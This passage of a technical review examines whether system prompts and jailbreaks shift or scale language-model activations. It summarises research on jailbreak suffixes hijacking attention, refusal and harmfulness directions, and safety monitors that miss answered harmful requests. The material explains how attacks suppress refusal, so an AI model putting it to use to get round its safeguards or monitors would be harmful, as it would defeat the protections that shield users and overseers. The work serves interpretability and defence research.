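The explanation is less convincing than the results. If the columns of W already span the whole output space, as those of large trained matrices usually do, neither method can leave that space and the restriction excludes nothing. Scaling may have caused less forgetting simply because it changed the model less. In the attention output matrices of GPT-2 Large, the change was 10% of the original weights' size for GAIN-FFN and 24% for LoRA. Without further tests, we can't conclude that this fully explains the difference, because LoRA still caused forgetting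 at a lower learning rate. But crediting the difference to scaling itself would require comparing the two methods with changes of equal size.

Yao and colleagues compared scaling with LoRA, a partial rewiring, so their comparison also doesn't test offsets. LoRA adds to the weights, so its effect on an activation h is BA·h, which varies with the input, while an offset is the same for every input. An offset, like a gain, leaves a neuron's preferred angle unchanged. For example, adding 10 spikes per second to a neuron that fires at 50 for one angle and 10 for another gives 60 and 20.

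Scaling individual units doesn't necessarily scale a feature. Suppose a feature axis weights two units equally, v = (0.71, 0.71). The activations (2, 0) and (0, 2) both have a feature value of 1.4. If we multiply the first unit by 1.5 and the second by 0.5, the feature values become 2.1 and 0.7. Because the same starting value a now leads to two different results, no formula of the form g·a + b can describe the change. The multipliers in ASGuard and GAIN scale units in this way, so each unit still responds most strongly to the same inputs, but a feature that combines several units may not.

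### Networks that can learn both

Some networks learn a scale and a shift together, which lets us see what training makes of each. The closest parallel to an instruction is a network for answering questions about pictures, which Perez, Strub and colleagues (2017) describe in *FiLM*. One part reads the question and produces two numbers, γ and β, for each feature map in the part that processes the picture. (A feature map is a grid that records how strongly some visual property is present at each place.) The picture network then replaces each map F with

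γF + β

The question affects the picture network only through these numbers, much as a system prompt might change how a model processes a request. This was enough for the network to answer 97.7% of questions correctly on a benchmark of computer-generated scenes. Its error rate was about half that of the best earlier method that used no extra supervision.

Perez and colleagues found that the question highlighted some feature maps and suppressed others. This fits the gain view well, but a shift can also suppress a map, because the network then sets negative values to zero. For example, subtracting 5 from a map whose highest value is 4 makes every value negative, so the whole map becomes zero.

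They also point out that many older networks used only a shift. These networks attached a description of the question, c, to a layer's ordinary input x, so the layer computed W₁x + W₂c, where the second term is constant for any given question. Supplying information as extra input therefore adds an offset in the first layer that reads it, although later layers can turn that offset into something else.

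*EquiFiLM* (Sahel-Schackis, Nomura and colleagues, 2026) isolates the contribution of the shift in a very different setting, a model that predicts the forces between atoms in electrically charged water. The charge sets a scale and a shift at every layer of the model.

| | Error in forces (meV/Å) | Error in energy (meV per atom) |
|---|---|---|
| No scale or shift | 21.3 | 6.08 |
| Shift only | 6.20 | 0.09 |
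| Scale and shift | 7.12 | 0.11 |

The network did just as well with only the shift. Sahel-Schackis and colleagues suggest that this is because adding charge changes the energy of every atom by about the same amount, and they expect scaling to matter more for conditions such as temperature. They didn't test a network with only a scale, so we can't tell whether scaling alone would have done as well.

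The nearest evidence from language models also favours offsets. Lai, Fraser and Titov (2025), in *Joint Localization and Activation Editing for Low-Resource Fine-Tuning*, developed a method called JoLA that changes the output z of each attention head to

z' = (1 + g_m·m) ⊙ z + g_a·a

Here m holds a multiplier for each entry, a is an added vector, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The gates g_m and g_a lie between 0 and 1. Training penalizes open gates, so a head ends up with scaling, an offset, both or neither, depending on what helps.

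Used alone, the offsets consistently improved performance more than the scaling did. Lai and colleagues suggest that scaling distorts activations because it changes them uniformly, but this doesn't fit their formula, which allows a different multiplier for each entry. Separate gates also worked better than one shared gate, so some heads probably benefit from one operation but not the other. On commonsense questions, the complete method raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 53.7% to 70.6% after training on 200 examples per task.

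JoLA learns a benchmark task from examples, which may require different changes from those a written instruction produces. Still, when training could use either adding or scaling, adding helped more, which weakens the idea that scaling is the natural way to redirect a trained language model.

### From an intervention to an explanation

Researchers have made models refuse more often either by adding a vector to the residual stream or by scaling attention heads. At most one of these changes can be a complete description of what a given system prompt does. A successful intervention shows that the model's behaviour is sensitive to that kind of change, but not that the change occurs when the model reads a prompt.

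The size of the intervention matters too. In the jailbreak tests with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the written instruction succeeded 0% of the time on its own and 59.4% with boosted attention, so the instruction alone did not produce enough of the boost's effect. The researchers tried boosts of up to 20 times, which can produce attention patterns that the model would never reach from text alone.

Evidence for the gain view would have to start with a prompt's effect on activations. Suppose a system prompt appears to multiply one attention head's output by 1.5. Researchers could first check that the factor stays near 1.5 across many requests, whether the head's output without the prompt is small or large. They could then keep the prompt and divide the head's output by 1.5. If the prompt works by amplifying that head, this should remove the prompt's effect on the reply.

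## What system prompts change inside the model

If a system prompt adds a fixed vector, it should change activations in the same way for every request and at every token. Researchers can test this by comparing a model's activations with and without an instruction. The comparisons so far are evidence against a single fixed vector. They provide much less evidence about whether system prompts multiply activations, partly because the usual statistics make this effect hard to detect.

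### Strength that varies from token to token

*Steer Like the LLM* makes the most direct comparison of activations with and without an instruction. A model writes a reply with the instruction in its prompt, then processes the same reply with the instruction removed. Because the reply is identical in both runs, the difference in activations at each token is the instruction's effect.

The size of the effect varies systematically from token to token. An instruction to be sycophantic had the largest effect at sentence markers and at points where the reply could turn towards or away from flattery. In some layers, the instruction added almost nothing except at the first few tokens of the question, while in nearby layers it affected many tokens.

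The researchers then tried to imitate the instruction with a vector whose strength depends on the activation h at each token:

h' = h + α · max(0, w·h + c) · z

Here z is the direction of the change and α is its overall strength. The learned parameters w and c determine how much of z each token receives, and tokens where w·h + c is negative receive none.

The formula describes a gain only when w points along z and c is 0. The change is then proportional to the feature's own value, so the formula multiplies that value wherever it is positive. In other cases, the strength of the change depends on some other property of the token. This is called gating, because one signal controls how much of another the model adds.

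Suppose two tokens both have a value of 2 on the sycophancy axis, but only one begins a sentence. If the gate opens at the start of a sentence and adds 3, the values become 5 and 2, so no single gain and offset can describe the change. The training did not force w to point along z, so the method's success is evidence that the strength of the effect depends on the token, but not specifically that the effect is a gain.

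Attention heads naturally gate an instruction's effect, because each token's query determines the share of attention the instruction gets. If a head gives the instruction a share of 0.3 at the start of a sentence and 0.03 in the middle, the instruction's contribution to the head's output is ten times as large at the start. The head also multiplies its output from the other text by 0.7 at the start and 0.97 in the middle. Within the head, the offset from the instruction and the gain on the other text therefore both vary by token.

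The table compares constant and token-dependent vectors on three personality traits. The researchers trained both kinds of vector to reproduce the instructed model's activations, then adjusted the vectors' strength until the replies were as coherent as those from the written instruction. Scores are out of 100.

| | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
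| Token-dependent vector, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Constant vector, every layer | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Token-dependent vector, every layer | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Written instruction | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Letting the strength vary helped a good deal when the researchers added vectors at one layer, but made little difference when they added them at every layer. This seems to be because the model itself can turn a constant addition into something closer to the token-by-token pattern of an instruction. At the point where the researchers added a single constant vector, the activations were further from the instructed ones than with no steering, but they became more similar in later layers. A constant vector can therefore steer well even if the instruction doesn't add one.

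Some instructions also do not shift activations in one consistent direction. For format instructions, such as writing without commas, token-dependent vectors at one layer had success rates of 55% to 66% when trained to produce the right replies. The rates were only 22% to 48% when the vectors were trained to reproduce the instructed activations, and for several instructions the match to those activations barely improved during training. *Steer Like the LLM* interprets this as a sign that one direction cannot capture what those instructions do.

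### Fading with distance

A prompt's effect also depends on its distance from the current token. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, placed the same human-written text after two different prompts and measured how much the residual streams differed t tokens later. The difference shrank roughly in proportion to 1/t^α.

If a head spread its attention evenly, a prompt of P tokens would receive P/(P + t) of that attention after t more tokens, and α would approach 1 at long distances. In trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, α was about 0.55 to 0.7 beyond the first few layers. With α = 0.6, the difference after 1,000 tokens is a quarter of what it was after 100.

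The rate of fading hardly depended on how different the prompts were. The difference between two unrelated sentences faded about as fast as the difference between two sentences that varied by one word. The direction of the difference also changed somewhat with the text that followed, so the average difference over many texts shrank faster than the individual differences did.

These prompts were mostly ordinary sentences from Wikipedia and other public collections. Models trained to follow system prompts may attend to them for longer. Still, the result makes it unlikely that a system prompt adds the same amount at the tenth token of a conversation as at the thousandth.

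An effect that fades over the reply can still be an offset at any given token, if it adds the same amount at that token whatever the user has asked. Variation between tokens rules out one constant vector for the whole reply, but separating an offset from a gain requires comparing different inputs at the same token.

### Fitting one rule to many inputs

In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) gave models the same texts or pictures with different questions, such as what topic a story was about or what emotion it expressed. They looked for a single rule that would convert every activation under the topic question into the matching activation under the emotion question. They tested three language models and three models that also accept images, and always measured activations at the last token of the prompt.

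They fitted five kinds of rule, each more flexible than the one before:

| Rule | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Shift | The same vector for every input |
| Rotation and uniform scaling | A turn of the whole set of activations, and one gain for all of them |
| Separate scaling | A different gain for each entry of the vector |
| Affine map | Any linear mixing of the entries |
| Neural network | Nonlinear changes |

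On held-out inputs, the shift explained the largest part of the change. Affine mixing contributed the next most, followed by rotation with uniform scaling. Separate scaling and the neural network added little.

This result is weaker evidence for the offset view than it looks, because fitting the shift first attributes part of a gain's effect to the shift. Suppose an instruction applies a gain of 0.5 and no offset to the earlier pair of requests, so their refusal values fall from 8 and 1 to 4 and 0.5. The squares of these changes add up to 16.25. If we subtract the average change of −2.25 from each change before squaring, the sum is only 6.125. The shift therefore accounts for 62% of the effect, even though the instruction applied no offset.

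The poor showing of separate scaling doesn't count for much against the gain view either, because those gains apply to single entries of the vector, while a feature axis usually combines many. Take a vector with two entries and the feature axis v = (0.71, 0.71). Doubling the feature turns the entries (x, y) into

(1.5x + 0.5y, 0.5x + 1.5y)

Each new entry contains some of the other. Cheng and Kriegeskorte's method would therefore count part of this pure gain as affine mixing.

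A shift moves every activation by the same vector, so it leaves the distances between activations unchanged. But when the question was about emotion, stories with the same emotion formed tighter groups, so an instruction of this kind must affect different inputs differently. Affine maps were the simplest rules that came close to reproducing this grouping.

Cheng and Kriegeskorte also replaced the activation at one layer with each rule's prediction and let the model answer. The shift alone changed the answers substantially, and each more flexible rule brought them closer to the answers the new question produced. The shift seems to account for much of the effect, but not all of it. It is less clear how far this applies to system prompts, since a question about emotion directly calls for separating stories by emotion.

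### How many layers a system prompt changes

In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) ran 17 models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 100 general questions, first with no system prompt and then with each of 20 short ones. They compared the activations at every layer using centred kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of similarity.

Let X and Y hold the activations without and with the system prompt, with one row per token. After subtracting each column's average,

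CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 if the tokens keep the same relationships to one another and lower if those relationships change. Usama and Chang counted a layer as changed if its average CKA fell below 0.95. Under identical prompts, CKA between two halves of the data averaged 0.997 with a standard deviation of 0.003, so this cut-off is about 16 standard deviations below the average.

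The percentages below are averages over the 14 smaller models.

| Type of system prompt | Example | Layers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | Act as a grumpy old man | 50.3% |
| Format | Use only bullet points | 44.5% |
| Domain | Act as a physics professor | 26.2% |
| Safety | Refuse requests about violence or hacking | 7.3% |
| Minimal | Be a helpful assistant | 4.9% |

Larger models showed the same pattern. In Llama 3.1 70B, persona prompts changed 81.5% of layers and safety prompts 9.1%. Length doesn't explain the difference, since the safety prompts were slightly longer on average than the persona prompts.

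Usama and Chang also trained a classifier to identify the type of system prompt from the difference between the activations with and without it. In the 14 smaller models, its accuracy averaged 97.8% and was above 85% at every layer, compared with 21% for guessing. They conclude that models encode a safety prompt throughout but make little use of it, and that this helps explain why jailbreaks work.

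CKA is below 1 for the persona and format prompts. Adding the same vector to every token would leave it at exactly 1, so these prompts must change some tokens differently from others. This agrees with the token-by-token measurements in *Steer Like the LLM*.

### Why safety prompts could matter more than CKA suggests

The conclusion about safety prompts is much weaker because, by Usama and Chang's formula, a safety prompt could have a large effect on refusal and still leave CKA close to 1. If a prompt adds the same vector at every token, subtracting the column averages removes it. If a prompt multiplies all activations by one number, that number cancels from the numerator and denominator. Usama and Chang point out that CKA ignores overall scale, but they don't apply this to their safety results.

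A gain along a single axis changes CKA, but only slightly if that axis accounts for little of the variation between tokens. For example, if activations vary equally and independently along 100 axes, one of which is the refusal axis, that axis accounts for only 1% of the variation.

| Change | CKA |
|---|---|
| Add any fixed amount along the refusal axis | 1 |
| Double the activations along all 100 axes | 1 |
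| Raise the refusal axis by 20% | 0.9991 |
| Lower the refusal axis by 20% | 0.9994 |
| Double the refusal axis | 0.96 |
| Remove the refusal axis | 0.995 |

All of these changes, including removing the axis completely, would leave the layer above the 0.95 cut-off. The exact numbers would differ for real activations, which vary far more along some axes than others. But Arditi and colleagues suppressed refusals in 13 models by removing one direction, so a small change in CKA doesn't imply a small change in behaviour.

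The classifier's success even fits the offset view rather well. The classifier worked on difference vectors, which keep the offset that CKA discards. If a safety prompt added nearly the same vector to every token, we would expect exactly this combination of an easily recognized difference and a CKA near 1. (The classifier may also have learned to recognize individual prompts instead of types, since there were only 19 with any text in them.)

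The questions covered topics such as facts, reasoning and creative writing, so most contained little for a safety prompt to act on. A safety prompt that works by gain should look almost inactive on such questions.

Usama and Chang tested whether the layers they identified affect behaviour. They replaced activations in the most changed layers with those from a run without the system prompt, then did the same for the least changed layers. In 16 of the 17 models, the most changed layers had the larger effect. However, the test used ten programming tasks and scored how much of each reply looked like code. It supports the link between CKA and format but does not show whether safety prompts affect refusals through small changes elsewhere.

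Usama and Chang compared restrictive safety prompts with one telling the model that it had no restrictions. Across layers, the two CKA profiles had an average correlation of 0.997, from which they infer that both kinds of prompt use the same computational pathways.

Prompts with opposite effects could produce the same CKA. Usama and Chang prove that if a prompt changes the centred activations by a small amount E, the terms proportional to E cancel out of CKA, leaving terms that depend on the square of E. E and −E therefore have nearly the same effect. In the table, raising and lowering the refusal axis by 20% give almost the same CKA. A restrictive prompt that added 4 to the refusal axis and a permissive one that subtracted 4 would both give a CKA of exactly 1.

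The two kinds of prompt may well act on the same layers. Researchers would have to measure the signed change along the refusal direction to find out whether both push activations the same way.

### Telling a model what to think about

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) measured how an instruction changes the strength of a chosen concept in a model's activations. Lindsey asked Claude models to copy a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". At each token of the copied sentence, Lindsey measured the cosine similarity between the activation and a vector for that word.

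All the models represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. This representation strengthened sharply at some tokens, with no obvious pattern. The gap between the two instructions usually appeared in the second half of the model. In Claude Opus 4.1, the word's representation returned to baseline by the final layer, so the model could represent aquariums internally without writing about them.

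Promising the model a reward for thinking about the word had about the same effect as directly telling it to. But the gap was much smaller or absent when the prompt only included a remark like "I don't often think about aquariums". The effect therefore depends on what the prompt asks for, not only on whether the word appears in a positive or negative phrase.

These results are hard to explain by gain alone. The copied sentence has nothing to do with aquariums, so its own aquarium signal should be close to zero, and multiplying that signal would keep it close to zero. The increase has to come from something the model adds, presumably information that attention heads copy from the instruction.

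The gap between the two instructions could still come from a gain on what the heads copy. If the instruction's tokens have a value of 10 on the aquarium axis, a head that gives them an attention share of 0.3 adds an offset of 3, while a share of 0.1 adds only 1. Cosine similarity is also hard to interpret because it divides by the length of the activation, so it can rise when the concept gets stronger or when everything else gets weaker.

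When told not to think about the word, most models still represented it more strongly than unrelated words. But according to *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026), a later study by Gurnee and colleagues found that telling models not to think about a concept made it no more detectable than if the prompt had never mentioned it. If either result holds, an instruction can do more than add a fixed amount of whatever it mentions.

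### A test that would separate offset from gain

Plotting each request's refusal value with a safety prompt (a') against its value without one (a) shows whether the prompt's effect is additive or multiplicative. McAdams and Maunsell used the same method to study attention in visual cortex. The slope of the line is the gain g.

The requests should become gradually more harmful, for instance from how to store bleach safely to how to make a poisonous gas from it. With only two groups, harmless and harmful, a straight line would always fit the two averages, so a curve would go unnoticed. Researchers should also find the refusal axis using separate requests without the system prompt, so that the prompt's effect doesn't determine the axis.

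Researchers would need to fit a separate line for each token position, because the effect varies along a reply and fades with distance. The model would have to process the same reply in both runs, since a refusal and an answer have different words at the same position. If the points at one position scatter widely around the line, a likely reason is that some other feature gates the effect.

Measuring the feature both in the residual stream and just after RMSNorm would help to locate any gain.

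| What the system prompt does | Slope in the residual stream | Slope after RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a small fixed vector | 1 | About 1 |
| Adds a fixed vector that greatly lengthens the residual vector | 1 | Below 1 |
| Amplifies the refusal feature | Above 1 | Usually above 1 |
| Takes attention away from the request | Below 1 | Below 1 |

Any added text can take attention away from the request, so comparing the system prompt with an empty one would mix the effect of its content with the effect of its length. The experiment therefore also needs a run with neutral text of the same length in place of the system prompt. If both texts give a slope of 0.8, the content of the safety instruction has not reduced the gain.

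Neutral text can also have effects. *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026) reports that random words inserted into questions activated features specific to those words, including ones for "banana" and "quantum". Many of the features activated by inserted words were the same regardless of the question, which is consistent with an offset. The core parts of the model's computation also became less active, as the normalization view predicts, but this decrease was statistically significant only for moderately and highly toxic insertions.

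Even a one-word system prompt can change which answer a model favours. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) measured how much such a prompt made a model favour a reckless answer over a safe one. In OLMo, the word "thing" had about as much effect as a word that described the reckless behaviour. Researchers should therefore try several neutral texts, in case one happens to affect refusal.

The remaining difficulty is noise in the starting values. Suppose each measured value is a + e, where e is an error unrelated to a. If e affects only the run without the system prompt, the expected slope is

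g · V_a / (V_a + V_e)

where V_a is the variance of the true values and V_e is the variance of the error. The requests with the highest readings are often those whose errors happened to be positive. Those errors don't recur in the run with the system prompt, so the second readings are less extreme and the line is too flat.

In the earlier example, the true values of 8 and 1 have a variance of 12.25. With an error variance of 3.06, a pure offset of −4 would give an expected slope of 0.8 and an intercept of −3.1. A researcher could easily mistake this for a gain below 1 and a smaller offset. Random error in a' alone would scatter the points without biasing the slope.

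This kind of noise can occur even when a model's calculations are repeatable. A request's wording may affect its reading on the refusal axis for reasons unrelated to harm, and a system prompt may change that effect. If the wording affects both readings equally, the estimated gain is biased towards 1 instead. With the same variances, a true gain of 0.5 would then appear as 0.6.

The line for the neutral text uses the same starting values, so errors that affect only those values flatten both lines by the same factor, and the ratio of the two slopes remains correct. To correct for errors that affect both readings, researchers could reword each request, measure the new version without the system prompt, and divide the covariance between this new reading and a' by its covariance with the original reading. The result is g if the errors from the two wordings are unrelated, because they then drop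 out of both covariances.

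## What jailbreaks change inside the model

A successful jailbreak usually lowers a model's refusal signal. The attack text could add an opposing amount along the refusal direction, which is an offset. It could also keep the model from writing the signal at full strength, for instance by drawing attention away from the harmful request, which is a loss of gain. Both can reduce the refusal feature to the same value, so researchers have to look at which parts of the model changed to tell the two apart.

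### Attention moves away from the request

Arditi and colleagues studied one attack suffix, a piece of text placed after a harmful request, in the small model Qwen 1.8B Chat. They ran 128 harmful requests alone, with the suffix, and with random text of the same length. The suffix lowered activation along the refusal direction to about the level of harmless requests. With the random text, the direction stayed strongly active at the last token, so length alone can't explain the suffix's effect.

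They then picked the eight attention heads that wrote most strongly along the refusal direction. When the suffix was present, these heads wrote much less along that direction, and their attention moved from the request to the suffix.

The suffix seems to reduce the gain of these heads. The request's tokens come before the suffix and can't attend to it, so they carry the same information as they would without it, but the heads copy less of that information. If the suffix only added an opposing offset, the heads would write about as much as they do without it, and some other component would write a negative amount.

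| | Harmful request | Harmless request | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack text | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| Attack text takes half the attention and adds nothing | 3.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Another component subtracts 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | 6 |

Arditi and colleagues compared harmful requests plus the suffix with harmless requests alone, so we can't tell from their results whether the gap shrank. The heads' output may also have fallen partly because the heads copied something negative from the suffix. Arditi and colleagues point out that they analyzed only one suffix in one model.

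Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, found a similar shift in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. For each attention head, they took the share of attention on the request with the attack text present and divided it by the share without the attack text. In Gemma, the median ratio across all heads was about 0.8 before the suffix was refined and 0.3 afterwards. The drop to 0.8 reflects the effect of adding almost any text, but most of the further drop must come from the suffix's content.

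For a suffix, this ratio is roughly the gain on the request's contribution to a head. The two would be equal if the head divided its attention among the request's tokens in the same proportions as it does without the suffix.

Two other classes of jailbreak, many-shot attacks and templates that wrap the request in a scenario, showed the same pattern. Hu and colleagues replaced varying amounts of the attack text with placeholders. The more text they left intact, the less attention the request received and the more often the attack worked. In these classes, some of the attack text comes before the request and can change how the model represents the request, so the ratio is a less reliable measure of gain.

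They did not measure the refusal direction. Their results show that the model attends less to the request but do not show what it copies from the attack text instead.

### A defence that sharpens attention

Hu and colleagues also tried to counteract the shift. Their defence divides each attention score by a number T below 1 before the softmax, while keeping the prompt's total share of attention unchanged. This raises every unnormalized weight to the power 1/T, so large weights grow relative to small ones.

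They tested the defence on prompts that had already succeeded, so the success rate without it was 100%.

| | Attack success with sharpening | Reply quality before | Reply quality after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 75% | 79.5 | 78.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53% | 79.1 | 76.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47% | 86.8 | 84.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 28% | 87.1 | 84.4 |

(Quality is the percentage of ordinary replies that a judge model preferred to those of an older model.)

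Sharpening blocked about half the attacks on average and slightly reduced quality, but it may not have returned attention to the request, because sharpening can raise or lower the request's share. Suppose the request has one token with a weight of 6 and the attack text has ten tokens with a weight of 1 each. The request then has 0.375 of their combined weight. Sharpening with T = 0.5 squares each weight, which raises the request's share to 36/46, or 0.78. If the request instead has six tokens with a weight of 1 each and the attack text has one token with a weight of 10, the request's share falls from 0.375 to 6/106, or 0.06.

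Hu and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities. In the second case, the attack may fail because the model loses information about what the user wanted. The defence therefore shows that the distribution of attention affects whether the attack succeeds, but is weak evidence that restoring the request's gain restores refusal.

### Suffixes that dominate the final tokens

In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) studied 1,200 suffixes on Gemma 2 2B, with further tests on Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.1 8B. When they blocked attention from the suffix to the few formatting tokens just before the reply, almost every attack failed. When they copied the attention outputs at those tokens from a successful attack into a failed attack with the same request, most of the failed attacks succeeded. Much of the suffixes' effect therefore passes through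 these few tokens.

They measured how much each stretch of text contributed to the attention output there. If Y is the total output of a layer's attention heads at the last token and Y_T is the part that comes from text T, then T's dominance is

D_T = (Y_T · Y) / |Y|²

Attack suffixes had dominance scores more than 1.5 times as high as other added text, including handwritten jailbreaks. The scores of all the text add up to 1, and in some layers the suffixes supplied nearly the whole output, so the request's score fell almost to zero. Suffixes with higher scores tended to work on more requests, with a rank correlation of 0.55 in one of the most informative layers.

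A request's dominance score can fall without the request losing gain. Suppose the request writes 4 along the refusal axis and the added text writes 4 in a perpendicular direction. The request's dominance is 16/(16 + 16), or 0.5. If the added text writes 12 instead, the request's dominance falls to 16/(16 + 144), or 0.1, although the request still writes 4. However, a measure based only on attention weights gave similar correlations, so a real shift in attention is probably involved.

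Ben-Tov and colleagues also tested a defence that can help separate the two explanations. They took the 1% of contributions from the user's text with the largest attention weights and multiplied them by 0.1. The attack success rate fell from 60% to 9% in Gemma, 16% in Qwen and 24% in Llama. Scores on two tests of ordinary ability fell by at most 2.2 points.

This edit reduces what the model copies from the suffix but doesn't shift attention from the suffix to the request. Blocking attention to the suffix before the softmax does both. The next table shows the effect of each repair on the example head, whose output on the harmful request was 7 before the attack.

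| | Attack text has a value of 0 | Attack text has a value of −4 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Shrink the attack text's contribution to 10% | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Block attention to the attack text | 7 | 7 |

The defence's success suggests that what the model copies from the suffix matters, as well as the attention the suffix takes from the request. If the suffix only took attention, shrinking the suffix's contribution would have no effect within the head.

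The suffix may add an offset that opposes the refusal signal, or it may add so much in other directions that RMSNorm weakens the signal before it reaches the next block. Ben-Tov and colleagues measured the size of the suffix's contribution but not which features it changed, so their design doesn't show whether the contribution is an opposing offset.

### Harmfulness without refusal

Some jailbreaks reduce refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. Reduced attention to the request seems not to explain these cases, because it should weaken all the information the model extracts from the request, including that it is harmful.

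Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction by comparing harmful and harmless requests at two tokens. The harmfulness direction comes from the last token of the request, where activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful. The refusal direction comes from the last formatting token before the reply, where activations grouped by whether the model went on to refuse.

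To separate the effects of the harmfulness and refusal directions, Zhao and colleagues asked the model whether a harmless request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

The change to "Certainly" is good evidence for a separate harmfulness direction, because simply steering towards refusal would not produce that word. The half of the test that relies on "No" is weaker, because "No" is a refusal word, and Zhao and colleagues counted it as one. They explained in an online discussion that the refusal direction may directly produce such words, so steering towards refusal could produce "No" regardless of what the model represents about harm.

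Under jailbreaks in general, the refusal signal fell, but for some the harmfulness signal stayed high. A detector that reads the harmfulness signal in Qwen2 caught 75% of persuasion-based jailbreaks, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model trained to detect unsafe text. These readings show that the refusal signal fell, but not whether the jailbreaks subtracted a fixed amount from it or scaled it down.

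The harmfulness signal doesn't always persist. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) used the same kind of readings, measured in standard deviations of the readings on harmless requests. Refusal readings were 6.3 to 8.3 for refused requests and 2.5 to 3.1 for answered ones. For 284 requests that flipped from refused to answered between two levels of the test, the refusal reading fell by 5.0. The harmfulness reading followed the same pattern, so a monitor that relied on it would miss many of the requests that the model answers.

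### Three patterns from three classes of attack

The studies may disagree partly because they examined different jailbreaks. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared three classes of jailbreak in Llama 3.1 8B and found similar patterns in Qwen2.5 7B. Its main measurements are from a late layer, where the harmfulness and refusal directions are nearly perpendicular.

| Class of jailbreak | Harmfulness before the reply | Refusal before the reply | Both signals during the reply |
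|---|---|---|---|
| Persona framing | High | Low | Strong |
| Rewriting the request's meaning | Low | High | Strong |
| Disguising the request as code | Low | Low | Moderate |

No single change along one direction can describe all three jailbreaks. Persona framing looks most like an attack on refusal. The model represents requests disguised as code as almost harmless on both measures, so this jailbreak has little signal to oppose.

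Rewriting is the hardest case to explain, because the refusal direction was active and the model still answered. The signal may have been too weak to cause a refusal, or something later in the model may have outweighed it. This result conflicts with the paper's general claim that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction.

The signals that return during the reply suggest a model can detect harm in what it is writing even if it did not detect harm in the request. But Chua and colleagues took each class's reading at the token where it peaked, which makes the signals look stronger than they are at a typical token.

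Their measurements don't separate offset from gain. The formula a' = g·a + b doesn't directly apply to rewritten requests, because it compares the same request with and without added text. A rewritten request may produce a weak harmfulness signal simply because its wording contains less evidence of harm, without anything subtracting from the original signal or scaling it down.

Chua and colleagues also fine-tuned the models so that harmful requests activated both directions together. In Llama, this reduced the success rate of rewriting attacks from 47% to 6%, but that of code-based attacks only from 35% to 29%. In Qwen, the success rate fell from 75% to 14% for rewriting attacks and from 42% to 34% for code-based attacks.

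They explain the difference by arguing that the training signal almost vanishes when an activation is perpendicular to both directions. That doesn't follow from their training method, which uses cosine similarity, a measure that changes fastest when two vectors are perpendicular. They also offer a more convincing explanation, that the trained link between harmfulness and refusal needs some harmfulness signal to act on, and disguised requests provide little. A mechanism that amplifies a signal likewise has little effect when the signal is weak.

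Refusal can also be weak when the prompt doesn't try to argue the model out of it. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports that the refusal direction was weaker in Llama 3.1 8B's activations when questions about hazardous knowledge were multiple-choice than when they were open-ended and the model refused them. The difference was tiny in Qwen3 8B, which had few refused questions to compare. Selecting open-ended questions that the model refused also biases the comparison towards finding a difference. Still, the Llama result is easier to explain if the model fails to add the refusal signal than if something in the prompt counteracts it.

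### How refusal depends on harm

If a model's representation of harmfulness normally causes it to refuse, a jailbreak could reduce refusal just by weakening that representation. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested this link in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks an activation into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Among these features, they identified one group for harm and another for refusal.

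Harm features help to cause refusal. Multiplying them by −3 lowered the refusal features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama, while multiplying random features by −3 lowered the refusal features by only 5% and 19%.

They then compared disguised harmful requests with openly harmful versions that the models refused. The table shows how much lower the features were in the disguised versions.

| | Refusal features | Harm features |
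|---|---|---|
| Gemma, successful jailbreaks | 73% | 49% |
| Gemma, failed jailbreaks | 18% | 30% |
| Llama, successful jailbreaks | 40% | 10% |
| Llama, failed jailbreaks | 10% | 5% |

We can estimate how much of the drop in refusal came through these harm features. Multiplying a feature by −3 lowers it by four times its original value. If refusal responds in proportion, the 49% drop in Gemma's harm features should lower its refusal features by 48% × 0.49/4, or about 6%. The same estimate for Llama is about 1%. The actual drops were 73% and 40%, so most of the effect seems not to have come through these harm features. The estimate is rough, since the response may not be proportional and features outside this small group may also represent harm.

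The percentages can't distinguish offset from gain, because either could produce any of them. Yeo and colleagues came closer in another experiment, where they added a suffix one token at a time to unchanged harmful requests and measured the extra effect of suppressing the harm features. In an example from Gemma, one word caused a large drop in refusal, and suppressing the harm features then lowered refusal by much less than before.

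A reduction in gain would produce this pattern. For example, suppressing the harm features might lower a refusal feature's value from 8 to 4.

| | Harm features intact | Harm features suppressed | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Suffix halves the refusal feature | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Suffix subtracts 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Suffix subtracts 6 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

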